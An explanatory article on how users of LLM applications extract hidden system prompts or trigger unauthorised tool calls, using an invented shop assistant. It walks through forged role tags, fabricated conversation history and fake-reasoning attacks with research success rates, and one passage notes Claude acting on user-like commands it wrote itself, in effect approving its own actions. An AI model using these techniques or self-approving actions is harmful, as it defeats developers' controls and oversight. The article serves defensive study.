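# Jailbreaking as escape from the user role: reaching hidden instructions and tools in AI applications

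## What a user of an AI application can and cannot reach

In computer security, jailbreaking means removing limits that a vendor or administrator has built into a system. In artificial intelligence, the word has two senses. The more common one is getting a model to write text that its maker trained it to refuse. The other is closer to the original meaning and concerns the applications that companies build on large language models. A user of such an application can write only in the user message, and has no direct access to the developer's instructions to the model or to the functions the model can call, such as looking up an order or paying out a refund. A user who reads those instructions, or gets those functions to run without permission, has escaped from the user role. Security writers disagree over whether to call this a jailbreak or a prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows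 untrusted text as if a trusted party had written it.

### The Unix jail

The original jail was part of the Unix operating system. Unix arranges files in a tree under a single root directory, and a program opens a file by giving its path from the root. The chroot command, which dates from 1979, changes which directory a running program uses as the root. The program can then name only the files below that directory, and it normally cannot open a file it cannot name.

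An early use of the word "jail" for a restricted computing environment comes from AT&T Bell Laboratories, where an intruder tried to get the password file of the company's internet gateway in January 1991. In *An Evening with Berferd*, Bill Cheswick describes sending the intruder a fake file and later building a chroot "Jail" in which to watch him. Colleagues advised Cheswick that the jail would not be perfectly secure, but that escape would be very difficult without compilers and certain other programs inside it. His team removed the commands that would have shown the intruder the rest of the machine, as well as several raw disk files that seemed too dangerous to leave. Cheswick later concluded that the jail was too hard to get right and never quite secure.

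Breaking out of this kind of jail is a form of privilege escalation, in which someone with limited rights on a machine gains those of a more powerful user. The most powerful user on Unix is called root. According to *Chroot*, a USENIX lecture slide, the mechanism restricts only access to files, root can escape from it, and a program inside can still reach the network or use up the machine's processor and memory. Cheswick's main lesson was that anyone who gets a login on a machine has a good chance of eventually becoming root, because many faulty programs run with high privileges and each is an opportunity to gain them.

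Owners of iPhones adopted the word "jailbreaking" for removing Apple's restrictions from their own devices, and users of AI models later adopted it from them. The comparison with a Unix jail works fairly well for what is kept out of reach, since hidden instructions and functions are off limits to the user of an AI application roughly as forbidden files were to the intruder. It works less well for the barrier itself, because the operating system applies chroot in the same way to every path a program requests, whereas the barrier in an AI application consists partly of a model's training.

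### One request, from the message box to the reply

An invented online shop sells kitchen goods and has an assistant on its website. The shop's developer pays an AI company to use a model and has written a *system prompt*, the instructions that come before the conversation and that the customer normally does not see. The developer uses it to ask for short, polite replies, allow refunds of up to £40 on late orders, and name the wholesaler who supplies the shop's kettles. The developer also instructs the model not to disclose the refund limit or the wholesaler's name. The model has three functions: `find_order`, `refund_order` and `read_reviews`. The *application code* is ordinary software that builds the model's input and acts on its output. A customer types a question about order 5512, a kettle that has not arrived.

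The application code puts the conversation into a list and gives each piece of text a *role*, a label for whose text it is. System text comes from the developer, and user text comes from the customer. Assistant text is the model's reply, reasoning is the working that many models write before replying, and tool text is what a function returns. Labels vary by company. In harmony, the format that OpenAI documents for its gpt-oss models, the developer's instructions go into a "developer" message, while a separate "system" message contains details such as the model's identity, the current date and how much reasoning the model should do. OpenAI notes that the developer message is what people usually call the system prompt.

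A language model, however, continues a sequence of tokens, the words and fragments of words into which software cuts text, so it cannot take in a list. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". The application code therefore passes the list through a *chat template*, which writes the entries out one after another and marks each with *role tags*. A role tag is one or more special tokens that show where a role's text begins or ends. Even models tuned from the same base can use different tags. In Hugging Face's example, one such model has a mark before and after each user message, while another has the speaker's role in front of every message. Either would perform drastically worse with the wrong tags.

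Many templates end with a tag that opens the assistant's turn. If the code leaves this tag out, the model may continue the customer's message instead of answering it, because the model only continues text. Only such tags separate the speakers in the sequence, and the model distinguishes between speakers only through behavior it learned to associate with the tags during training.

The functions also enter the sequence as text. Hugging Face's *Tool use* explains that the software reduces each function to its name, its arguments and their types, and a short description of its purpose, leaving out the code inside. The model chooses among these descriptions. Any check that the shop's programmers have written into the code of `refund_order` does not appear in the sequence, and a customer cannot get past it by persuading the model.

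The model now calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process. The result is either a reply or a *tool call*, structured output that names a function and gives its arguments. For the missing kettle, the model should call `find_order` with the number 5512. Harmony has one special token that ends a tool call and another that ends a finished answer, and the software stops generating when either appears.

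At this point nothing has happened in the shop's database, because "a model cannot actually call the tool itself", as Hugging Face puts it. The application code has to extract the call from the output, run the function, and add both the call and its result to the conversation. It then sends the longer conversation through the model again, and the model writes an answer based on the order record. In harmony, the second pass also includes the reasoning from the first, so that the model can continue from it. After a final answer, the code should generally drop the old reasoning.

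By the end, the sequence for this one request has seven parts. The table lists them in order, paraphrased and without the role tags.

| Role | Content | Produced by | Visible to the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Tone of replies, the £40 refund rule, the wholesaler's name, the instruction not to disclose them | Developer | No |
| System | Descriptions of the three functions | Developer | No |
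| User | Question about order 5512 | Customer | Yes |
| Reasoning | Working that concludes with the need to look up the order | Model | Usually not |
| Assistant | Tool call to `find_order` with the order number | Model | Usually not |
| Tool | Order record: dispatched on Monday, now with the courier | Application code, from the shop's database | No |
| Assistant | Reply that the courier has the kettle | Model | Yes |

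The customer wrote one of the seven parts and can count on seeing only two. But the model uses the whole sequence to generate every token, including those in the reply, so the reply can depend on the refund rule even though the customer cannot see it.

### Where an application can enforce the limits

An application can restrict customers to the user role at three points along this path: the code that builds the sequence, the model, and the code that runs tool calls.

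The code that builds the sequence assigns a role to each piece of text. OpenAI (2024) specified in an early edition of its rules for model behaviour that the application always sets a message's role and the model never generates it. If a customer claims to be the shop's developer, the template still tags the claim as user text, unless the code lets customers type the tags themselves. The code also controls what information the model receives. If the developer leaves the wholesaler's name out of the system prompt and no function returns it, a customer cannot get it from the shop's records by talking to the model.

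The labels can be coarse. At that time, OpenAI described the user role as holding input from end users or, as a catch-all, any data the developer wanted to give the model. A developer who pasted a supplier's brochure into a user message would have given the brochure the same label as the customer's own input.

The model receives the tags as tokens like any others. They affect its behavior because it has been trained to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which system text outranks user text and user text outranks tool output. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a "chain of command" for reconciling conflicting instructions, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as the framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. The full order in Harmony is system, developer, user, assistant, tool. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and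 Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a user tag should tell the model that the text comes from outside, may be hostile and needs a response, while a tool tag should mark outside content that the model takes into account but never obeys.

Training makes the right behaviour likely but does not guarantee it. Suppose that a certain kind of message gets the shop's model to reveal the refund rule once in a hundred attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63 per cent for a hundred attempts and 95 per cent for three hundred. An attacker who learns from each refusal and changes the wording may need far fewer attempts. Some developers have the software always pick the most likely token, which in principle gives the same message the same reply, but they still cannot list in advance which messages will succeed. Attacks can also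 succeed against models that do well on standard tests of prompt injection. Ye and colleagues point to earlier studies in which human attackers and adaptive methods routinely came close to 100 per cent success against models with near-perfect scores on such tests.

Programmers can make the code that runs tool calls as strict as they like. A call to `refund_order` is only text until this code acts on it. The code can identify the customer from the login, so it can reject a refund on someone else's order, refuse any sum above £40, or hold the request for a member of staff. These checks give the same result whatever the customer wrote and however badly the model misjudged it. Programmers may get a check wrong or forget it, but once someone finds and fixes the fault, the same trick stops working, whereas nobody can be confident that another round of training will stop a trick that fooled the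 model.

A developer can often choose whether to put a rule in the system prompt, where it amounts to a request to the model, or in a tool's code, which can enforce it. The shop's £40 limit is in the system prompt. If `refund_order` has no limit of its own, a customer who persuades the model can get a refund of £400. Cheswick's warning about programs with high privileges fits this case closely, because the function moves money on the shop's authority and the model that calls it takes its input from strangers.

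### The threat model

In security engineering, a *threat model* describes who the attacker is, what access they have and what they want. In escape from the user role, the attacker is the application's user, who might be a customer, a competitor or someone passing the time. They can send messages, see the replies and usually start new conversations as often as the application permits. Given the arithmetic above, that is a good deal of access. They cannot get into the shop's servers, see the system prompt or the function results, or inspect or change the model.

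An attacker may want to read hidden text or trigger actions. The main hidden text is the system prompt, but the function descriptions are also useful because they show what there is to attack. The model's reasoning can also be hidden. For example, OpenAI advises developers not to show users the reasoning of its gpt-oss models, which it did not train to the safety standards of their final answers. The actions are whatever the functions can do, which for the shop includes paying out money.

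An attack on the hidden text succeeds when the attacker recovers all or a substantial part of the actual system prompt. A plausible invention by the model does not count, though the user may not be able to tell the difference. An attack on the functions succeeds when the application runs a function that the user has no right to use, or runs a permitted one with arguments that the user has no right to set, such as another customer's order number. Triggering a tool call is not enough, because customers routinely do so legitimately, as with the question about order 5512. If the model emits a forbidden call and the code rejects it, the attack has failed, though the developer should still be concerned. A customer who gets the assistant to write an obscene limerick has embarrassed the shop but has not reached its hidden text or restricted functions.

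This attacker is in a much weaker position than an *API customer*, someone whose software sends requests straight to the AI company's programming interface. The shop's developer is one. An API customer writes the system prompt, picks the functions, and can supply a whole transcript in which the model appears to have said things it never said. Anthropic explains in its documentation for the Claude models that its interface keeps no conversation between requests by default, though a beta option holds it for a short while. The API customer normally sends the full history each time, and the earlier assistant messages in it need not have come from Claude. People who run a model on their own machines can go further. Hugging Face documents how to write the first words of a reply, or of the reasoning, and have the model continue from there, which helps to get output in a fixed format.

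This difference affects how to interpret evidence. An API customer who gets a model to recite its system prompt has recovered her own text. When researchers write both sides of a transcript, they measure what someone in a developer's position can do. The result applies to the shop's customers only if they could achieve the same thing from the message box, which is sometimes possible. For example, if the interface keeps no history, the application has to store it, and a careless developer might store it in the customer's browser and trust whatever the browser sends back. The customer could then rewrite the assistant's earlier replies as freely as any API customer.

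In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker is a third party who plants text in a web page, file or other content that the model reads, and the model follows it as if it came from a trusted party. Ye and colleagues distinguish these attacks by channel, since they arrive through tool output, while the user's own attacks arrive through user messages. In the shop, they would arrive through `read_reviews`, because text that anyone posts in a review may later enter another customer's conversation. That customer is then the likely victim. Checking that an order belongs to the logged-in customer would not stop a planted instruction to cancel or refund it, because the order does belong to that customer.

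## How escaping the user role differs from eliciting disallowed text

A customer of the online shop can try either kind of attack from the same message box. But someone who asks the assistant how to make a nerve agent wants nothing that belongs to the shop, and uses the assistant only because it is convenient.

| Point of comparison | Escape from the user role | Eliciting disallowed text |
|---|---|---|
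| Whose rule the attacker breaks | The application developer's | The model maker's |
| What counts as success | The attacker reads hidden text, or a function runs without permission | The model writes what its maker trained it to refuse |
| Who bears the harm | The company that runs the application, or its other users | Anyone whom the text later helps to hurt, and often nobody |
| How testers judge success | They compare the output with the real prompt, or check the log of function calls | A person or another model rates how harmful the text is |
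| Who can repair the fault | The developer, in code or by editing the prompt, and the model maker in part | Mostly the model maker |

### Rules, harm, proof and repair

The shop's developer decided that customers may not know the refund limit. Another shop using the same model could publish its limit, and a customer who got that shop's assistant to state it would break no rule. The ban on nerve-agent recipes comes from the AI company and applies in both shops. This difference disappears when the AI company is also the developer. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and writes the instructions that come before a ChatGPT conversation, so a user who extracts either those instructions or a nerve-agent recipe breaks OpenAI's rules.

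A developer can also forbid text that the model's maker allows. The developer might instruct the shop's assistant to discuss only kitchen goods, and a customer might still get it to write a history essay. That breaks the developer's rule, but the customer hasn't read anything hidden, and no function has run.

The harm from an escape falls on people connected with the application. If the assistant pays out £400 against the rules, the shop loses the money, and if it cancels another customer's order, that customer doesn't get what they bought. The harm from disallowed text depends on what the reader does with it and whether they could have found it elsewhere. An obscene limerick does little damage, but a working recipe for a pathogen could kill people with no connection to the shop.

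Testers who study escapes can usually check the result against a known answer. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) define the attacker's goal as recovering all or part of a protected prompt, and they compare the model's responses with that prompt. If the attacker's goal is a forbidden refund, testers can check the log for it. Judging whether a prompt has leaked still takes some judgement, because a response can contain half the text or a close paraphrase. When Nayan and colleagues put their detector in front of several models, the remaining leakage was between 0.00 and 0.01 if they required an exact match and between 0.01 and 0.09 if they accepted a matching substring.

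When the goal is harmful content, there is no correct text to compare the response with. *Beyond the Prompt* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to get such content out of commercial models and uses another language model to rate each response. The rating *J* is converted to a harmfulness score, *H* = 20*J*, and an attempt counts as a success when *H* reaches a threshold *θ*. A stricter judge or a higher *θ* would lower the success rate even if the responses stayed the same. A 60 per cent success rate at extracting prompts therefore doesn't measure the same thing as a 60 per cent success rate at eliciting harmful text, even on the same model.

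In practice, the two attacks differ most in how easily they can be fixed. The shop's developer can add a £40 check to `refund_order` in an afternoon and can delete the wholesaler's name from the system prompt. She can also filter the assistant's replies to catch nerve-agent recipes, but she cannot retrain the model to refuse them more reliably. OpenAI cites the difficulty of repair as its reason for excluding model safety issues from its security bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws. In its rules as of November 2025, it called such issues "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and said that addressing them often takes substantial research.

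The division is blurred because better training on the instruction hierarchy also helps prevent escapes. But companies still use it to decide who has to act. In its *Copilot Bounty Program*, Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in an OpenAI model directly to OpenAI. In a bounty event for Microsoft 365 Copilot in February and March 2026, Microsoft also excluded flaws in insecurely designed agents that users had built, leaving those flaws to the agents' builders.

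### Jailbreak or prompt injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on websites that paste whatever a visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of a command can get the database to run it. Willison (2024), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* because he kept seeing people use it to mean jailbreaking. His definitions appear in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. He calls an attack prompt injection only if it targets an application that joins untrusted input from a user to a trusted prompt from the developer. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model itself.

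By these definitions, a customer who gets the shop's assistant to recite its system prompt or pay an excessive refund has carried out a prompt injection. The application code joined the customer's message to the developer's instructions, and the model followed the message over the instructions. But joining the two does not by itself distinguish injection from jailbreaking, because the same code also joins a customer's request for a nerve-agent recipe to the same system prompt. That request is a jailbreak in Willison's sense because it targets the model's trained refusal. The joining test is more useful for ruling out injection, since a request sent to a bare model with no system prompt can be a jailbreak but cannot be an injection.

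In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, published on the website Learn Prompting, Schulhoff (2024) recalls that he used to think of prompt injection as tricking a model into doing something bad, and of jailbreaking as the special case in which the bad thing breaks a company's terms of service. He writes that an exchange on X involving Willison and two other specialists in these attacks, Riley Goodside and Kai Greshake, changed his mind. He now says prompt injection happens because current model designs cannot tell a developer's original instructions from a user's input.

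Two widely used security catalogues reportedly take a view closer to Schulhoff's earlier one. They are the 2025 list of language-model risks from OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the research organisation MITRE. According to Pillar Security, a company that sells AI security products, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Pillar Security grants that this has some logic, since both attacks work through crafted input, but objects that the grouping hides differences that matter to people buying or designing defences. The objection is fair, even from a vendor, because a filter that recognises nerve-agent recipes would not stop a polite request for a £400 refund.

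Nayan and colleagues sort attacks by objective. Prompt injection tries to override an application's instructions, jailbreaking tries to get around behavioural or safety restrictions, and system-prompt extraction tries to obtain the hidden instructions. They add privacy leakage, where the aim may be to obtain training data or personal information. An attacker can use an injection or a jailbreak as a step towards extraction, but success at one objective does not establish success at another. A model that produces disallowed text may still not reveal its system prompt, and vice versa. This is the most useful of the classifications for reading test results, because it keeps readers from treating a figure for one kind of attack as a measure of another.

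The same act can therefore have several names. If a user gets the shop's system prompt through the message box, Willison would call it prompt injection, and Nayan and colleagues would call it system-prompt extraction. Someone thinking of the Unix jail or the locked iPhone could reasonably call it a jailbreak. Getting an unauthorised refund is prompt injection under both Willison's definition and that of Nayan and colleagues, because it overrides the shop's instructions.

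### Cases that are easy to misclassify

In June 2026 Anthropic took its AI model Claude Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks over what was called a "jailbreak". It had released the model on 9 June with safeguards meant to keep people from using it for cyberattacks. On 12 June the US government sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality quickly, so it shut the model off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

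According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak the model. It described the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. At the end of the month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that researchers at Amazon had used prompts that got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

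The dispute in this account was over how harmful Fable 5's output was, and it didn't involve a hidden prompt or a function that the user had no right to run. The rule at issue was Anthropic's own, about how much help Fable 5 should give with software vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that the output was not very harmful because weaker models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model that Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to present the finding as minor because the government had blocked its product. But Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with both the government and Amazon, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

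When a jailbreak produces disallowed text, it is a sensible defence that other models can produce the same text, because the jailbreak then adds little danger. That defence would not work for an escape, since no other model has the shop's wholesaler in its system prompt or can pay money out of the shop's account. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks has the same limit. It uses four criteria: how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of offensive task it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. A customer who steals £400 gains money but no new capability, so the theft would score close to zero on the first criterion.

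The fix was also typical of those used for disallowed text. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and outputs, to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. A £40 check in `refund_order` would not block customers who were entitled to a refund.

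A function call does not make an attack an escape either. Liu and colleagues found that models can put harmful text in a function call's arguments as well as in an ordinary reply. Their attacker is an API customer who supplies the function descriptions, and they exclude applications whose functions are fixed on the server, as the shop's are. They make no claim about real-world unauthorised tool use, which would also require permission to use the tools and a way past the application's own safeguards.

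The chatbot of a California car dealer, Chevrolet of Watsonville, provides a case that fits neither column of the table. In December 2023 a visitor to the dealer's website got the chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar and to describe the offer as legally binding. Model makers do not generally train their models to refuse to discuss cheap cars, so this was not disallowed text in the usual sense. By Willison's definition it looks like a prompt injection, because the visitor's text overrode whatever the dealer wanted the chatbot to do. But the visitor did not read anything hidden, and he received only the chatbot's text, not the car.

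If the dealer's software had turned each agreed price into an order without checking it, the same conversation would have got him the car. Even without an order, a company may be liable for a promise its chatbot makes, but that is a question of contract and consumer law.

### What companies accept as a vulnerability

Companies apply these distinctions when they decide which flaws their bug bounties cover. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 companies that build substantial AI products. They found that 36 per cent of the companies had no channel for reports, and only 48 companies, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among policies that addressed these issues, 71 per cent treated prompt injection as in scope, compared with 45 per cent for harmful output and 27 per cent for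 jailbreaking. By contrast, most of the publicly reported AI incidents that Piao and colleagues examined concerned the safety of content.

One argument for the companies' preference is that a security flaw is defined by its result. On this view, as Piao and colleagues describe it, a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, applies the same reasoning in its severity ratings. It does not count harmful content as a security vulnerability unless the behaviour affects a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

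The four large companies in the next table have written more specific rules. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 alongside its older security programme. Google set out criteria for AI flaws in 2023 and started a separate AI programme in October 2025. Microsoft publishes severity ratings for AI vulnerabilities and bases its Copilot awards on them. Anthropic runs its jailbreak programmes through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform.

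| Company | Disallowed text | Disclosed system prompt | Unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No in the standing programmes, yes in occasional special ones | Not named, though exposed proprietary information counts | Yes |
| Google | No | In the rules of 2023 to early 2025, only if it contained sensitive information | Yes, if it alters a victim's account or data |
| Microsoft | Reviewed separately, typically without an award | No | Yes, chiefly when it affects another user |
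| Anthropic | Yes, for universal jailbreaks and for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Outside the subject of its jailbreak programmes | Outside the subject of its jailbreak programmes |

OpenAI says a jailbreak does not qualify if it only produces rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. It accepts reports of harmful actions by its agents, and it sends reports of users reaching data or features beyond their permissions to the security programme, which is where most escapes would go. A prompt injection by a third party must work at least half the time. That threshold is reasonable for text planted in a web page, since the attacker may get only one chance at each victim, but it would be a poor standard for a user attacking from the message box, who can retry a trick that works one time in a hundred until it succeeds.

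Google has reworded its bug bounty rules since 2023 but has largely kept its position. Google (2023) accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account, and excluded jailbreaks that produced bad content in the attacker's own session. A March 2025 copy of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* does the same. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the October 2025 programme excludes both prompt injections and jailbreaks as content issues, but covers changes to a victim's account or data. A researcher who reports an injection now has to show what effect it had.

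Anthropic appears to be an exception because it pays for disallowed text, but only for a narrow purpose. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is meant to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that reliably gets past the company's classifiers whatever the question. OpenAI has paid for similar work, and its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that would get the model to answer all ten of its biology and chemistry safety questions. Both companies were testing a particular barrier against text that could help someone cause serious harm, which gave them something definite to judge.

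Microsoft takes the clearest position on system prompts and does not consider extracting them a vulnerability, but it rates extracting another user's confidential input as Important, its second-highest grade. It rates a prompt injection Critical if an attacker can use it to take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user clicking anything, and Important if the user has to click. The Copilot programme typically pays nothing for injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker.

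These rules don't fit the shop's situation well. A customer who talks the assistant into an excessive refund on his own order costs the shop money but harms no other customer. Under Microsoft's rules for Copilot, a comparable report might still qualify as improper access control, for which the company pays up to $20,000. The researcher would have to show that the code behind the refund function lacked a check, and the conversation that persuaded the model would count only as the means of reaching that flaw.

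## How text in a user's message acquires the authority of another role

A customer who wants to talk a shop's AI assistant into a £400 refund has only the message box, and text typed there should carry only a customer's authority. The customer can try to gain more by typing role tags, hoping the software treats them as real, or by changing the record of what the assistant said earlier. The shop can prevent both with ordinary programming. It is much harder to stop the customer from writing in the style of the developer or of the model's own reasoning, and models often respond more to a text's style than to its role tag.

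### Forged role tags

A tokenizer is software that splits text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. When developers train a model for conversation, they add the special tokens used in role tags to its vocabulary. *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes special tokens as indivisible, meaning the tokenizer never splits one or merges it with the text beside it. Each also has a written form, a short string of characters that programmers use in the chat template.

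The written form can let a customer forge a tag if the shop's application code pastes the customer's message into the template as plain text and then tokenizes the whole result. The tokenizer can't distinguish the characters the customer typed from those the template supplied, so it can turn a typed tag into a real one. The customer could then close the user message early and open a system message in which the developer appears to raise the refund limit. SQL injection exploits the same kind of mistake.

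The code can repair the fault by tokenizing the customer's message separately, with special tokens switched off, and then putting the numbers for the real role tags around it. A typed tag then becomes a few ordinary tokens. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a user types a reasoning tag into Claude, and the model might receive an opening bracket, a word and a closing bracket. The repair works for every possible message because the code has no way to turn user text into a special token. Deleting typed tags is a weaker repair because the filter has to know every special token, and a deletion can join the characters on either side into a new tag.

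Forged tags mainly threaten services that run open-weight models, because anyone can look up those models' templates. Zhu and colleagues consider direct forgery infeasible from the message box of a chatbot whose maker keeps the template private. Even with open-weight models, earlier attacks of this kind did worse than expected on real services, because the services wrap each message in their own tags, which garbles the forged conversation. Zhu and colleagues found a way around the wrapping and tested it on four models in the laboratory and on seven online services. When no separate filter screened the messages, it worked about as well as the best attacks that rely on wording alone. They aimed to make the models produce disallowed text. They expect prompt injection to benefit in a similar way but did not test this.

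They also found that an attacker could get around a service that removes every special token from user messages. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and some ordinary tokens have embeddings close enough to those of special tokens to partly take their place. Correct encoding ensures that every real role tag in the sequence comes from the application code, but users are still allowed to send ordinary tokens, and the model may respond to text that resembles a role tag.

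### Invented conversation history

A model's only record of a conversation is the sequence it receives. If that sequence contains an assistant message agreeing to refund £400 on order 5512, the model continues from there, whether or not it wrote the message. When the text of such a message is forged, its role tag is still genuine because the application code added it, so tokenizing user text separately does not help.

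Zhu and colleagues point out that APIs, even those for closed models, by design let customers supply an invented conversation history. The API applies the chat template itself, so the caller can assign messages to any role the API accepts without knowing the special tokens.

The shop's customers could do the same only if its code accepted forged role tags or trusted a history stored in their browsers. The shop can protect the history by keeping it on its own server, or by signing each stored message cryptographically and rejecting any that has changed. A customer can then only write a fake transcript inside a single message, between real user tags. Ye and colleagues count this as prompt injection when the transcript imitates earlier replies to suggest that the model has already complied.

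A model can also mistake its own words for the user's when nobody is attacking it, even if the tags are correct and the history is unaltered. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes, in its own turn, something that sounds like a user's command and later acts on it as if the user had said it. In applications that require the user's approval before the model acts, the model may in effect give that approval itself.

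### Text that sounds like another role

In their paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ye and colleagues trace such failures to *role confusion*, in which a model treats text as coming from the role it sounds like rather than the role in its tag. They tested for it with an attack that imitates the model's reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Reasoning is a useful role for an attacker to imitate because a model normally acts on the conclusions of its reasoning without rechecking them.

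The researchers tested six OpenAI models on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. For each request, a second model wrote fake reasoning in the target model's style, concluding that the request was allowed. The researchers sent the request and the fake reasoning together in one user message and did not revise the message if it failed. The attack success rate was between 0 and 4 per cent without the fake reasoning and averaged 60 per cent with it. The rate with fake reasoning exceeded 80 per cent on gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, and ranged from 17 to 52 per cent on three GPT-5 models.

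Fake reasoning succeeded about as often when it gave an absurd reason for allowing a request, such as the colour of the user's shirt, as when it gave a plausible one. Ye and colleagues infer that the models did not assess these reasons as a stranger's claims, because they would have rejected the absurd ones if they had.

The style of the fake reasoning made a large difference. Rewriting it in ordinary prose with the same argument lowered the average success rate from 61 to 10 per cent. In a more detailed test on gpt-oss-20b, changing only the grammar, from clipped fragments to full sentences, lowered the rate from 61 to 26 per cent. Replacing only a two-word phrase lowered it to 42 per cent, and changing only the pronouns to 58 per cent.

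A second experiment gave the models a command line and asked them to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded 26 per cent of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2 per cent on the other models. Adding fake reasoning raised the rates to between 56 and 70 per cent.

The first experiment measures disallowed text and the second measures indirect prompt injection. Neither tested whether a user could read a system prompt or trigger a forbidden function, so the percentages do not show how often the shop's customers would succeed. The results are relevant to the shop because a customer's message also carries a low-ranking tag and the customer chooses its style.

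### Measuring roles inside the model

An attack can succeed because the model misidentifies the source of a text, or because it identifies the source correctly and complies anyway. To tell these apart, Ye and colleagues built *role probes*, small classifiers that estimate a token's role from the model's internal numbers. At each layer of its network, a model represents a token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. For a hidden state *h*, the probe calculates the probability of each role *r* as

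P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ),

where *s* runs over all the roles and training sets the weights *w* and the constants *b*. The probability for the reasoning role is the token's "CoTness". "Userness", "Toolness" and "Systemness" are the equivalents for other roles.

Ye and colleagues trained the probe on 250 passages of ordinary web text, putting each one inside the tags of five roles in turn to make 1,250 sequences. Because the wording is the same under every tag, the probe can learn only how the tag changes the hidden states of the words inside it. In real conversations, text inside reasoning tags also sounds like reasoning, so a probe trained on them could get nearly every answer right by recognising style, and its scores would not measure the effect of the tags. The researchers excluded the hidden states of the tags themselves. Where a template would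 have pushed one role's text further along the sequence, they added filler to the others to even out the positions.

They then applied the probe to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85 per cent CoTness, while the user's text averaged 3 per cent and the replies 5 per cent. When they removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83 per cent. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, as if a user had typed all of it, the reasoning scored 85 per cent CoTness and 2 per cent Userness.

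So a probe that had learned only the effect of tags gave high scores to untagged text in the right style. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in the same way, and that style overrides the tag when the two conflict. They add in a footnote that the two representations may overlap only along the directions the probe measures. The percentages are also not degrees of belief, because the probe has to divide 100 per cent among the roles it knows, even for text quite unlike the web pages it was trained on.

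After testing one conversation, the researchers repeated the test with 200 conversations on four open-weight models. They took text written by real users and compared its Userness score under the correct user tags with its score under tool tags. If the models relied on the tags, the score would fall to about zero under tool tags.

| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Toolness under tool tags |
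|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags did have an effect, since Userness fell in every model, but it was small compared with that of the writing.

The scores also predicted which attacks would succeed, before the model had generated anything. Ye and colleagues measured the CoTness of the fake reasoning in 626 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, half in the original style and half rewritten, and grouped the attempts by score. The success rate rose from 9 per cent in the lowest group to 90 per cent in the highest.

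For the hidden-command attack, the researchers kept the command fixed and varied the text around it, using 212 templates. They could not vary the style as before because users have no single style. Some templates had a plain-language label for the source of the text, and others used the tags of different companies' models, which are ordinary text to gpt-oss-20b. Templates that attributed the command to a user made up 24 per cent of the set but all of the top 5 per cent by Userness. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2 per cent in the group with the lowest Userness to 70 per cent in the highest.

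Userness predicted success even after the researchers controlled for the role each template declared. Userness was measured from 0 to 1 and had a regression coefficient of 6.01, so an increase of 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8. A false claim about who is speaking therefore seems to work partly by changing how the model represents the command that follows. Repairing the tokenizer is not enough to prevent this, because a borrowed tag can have an effect without containing any real special tokens.

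### Why a long system prompt loses authority

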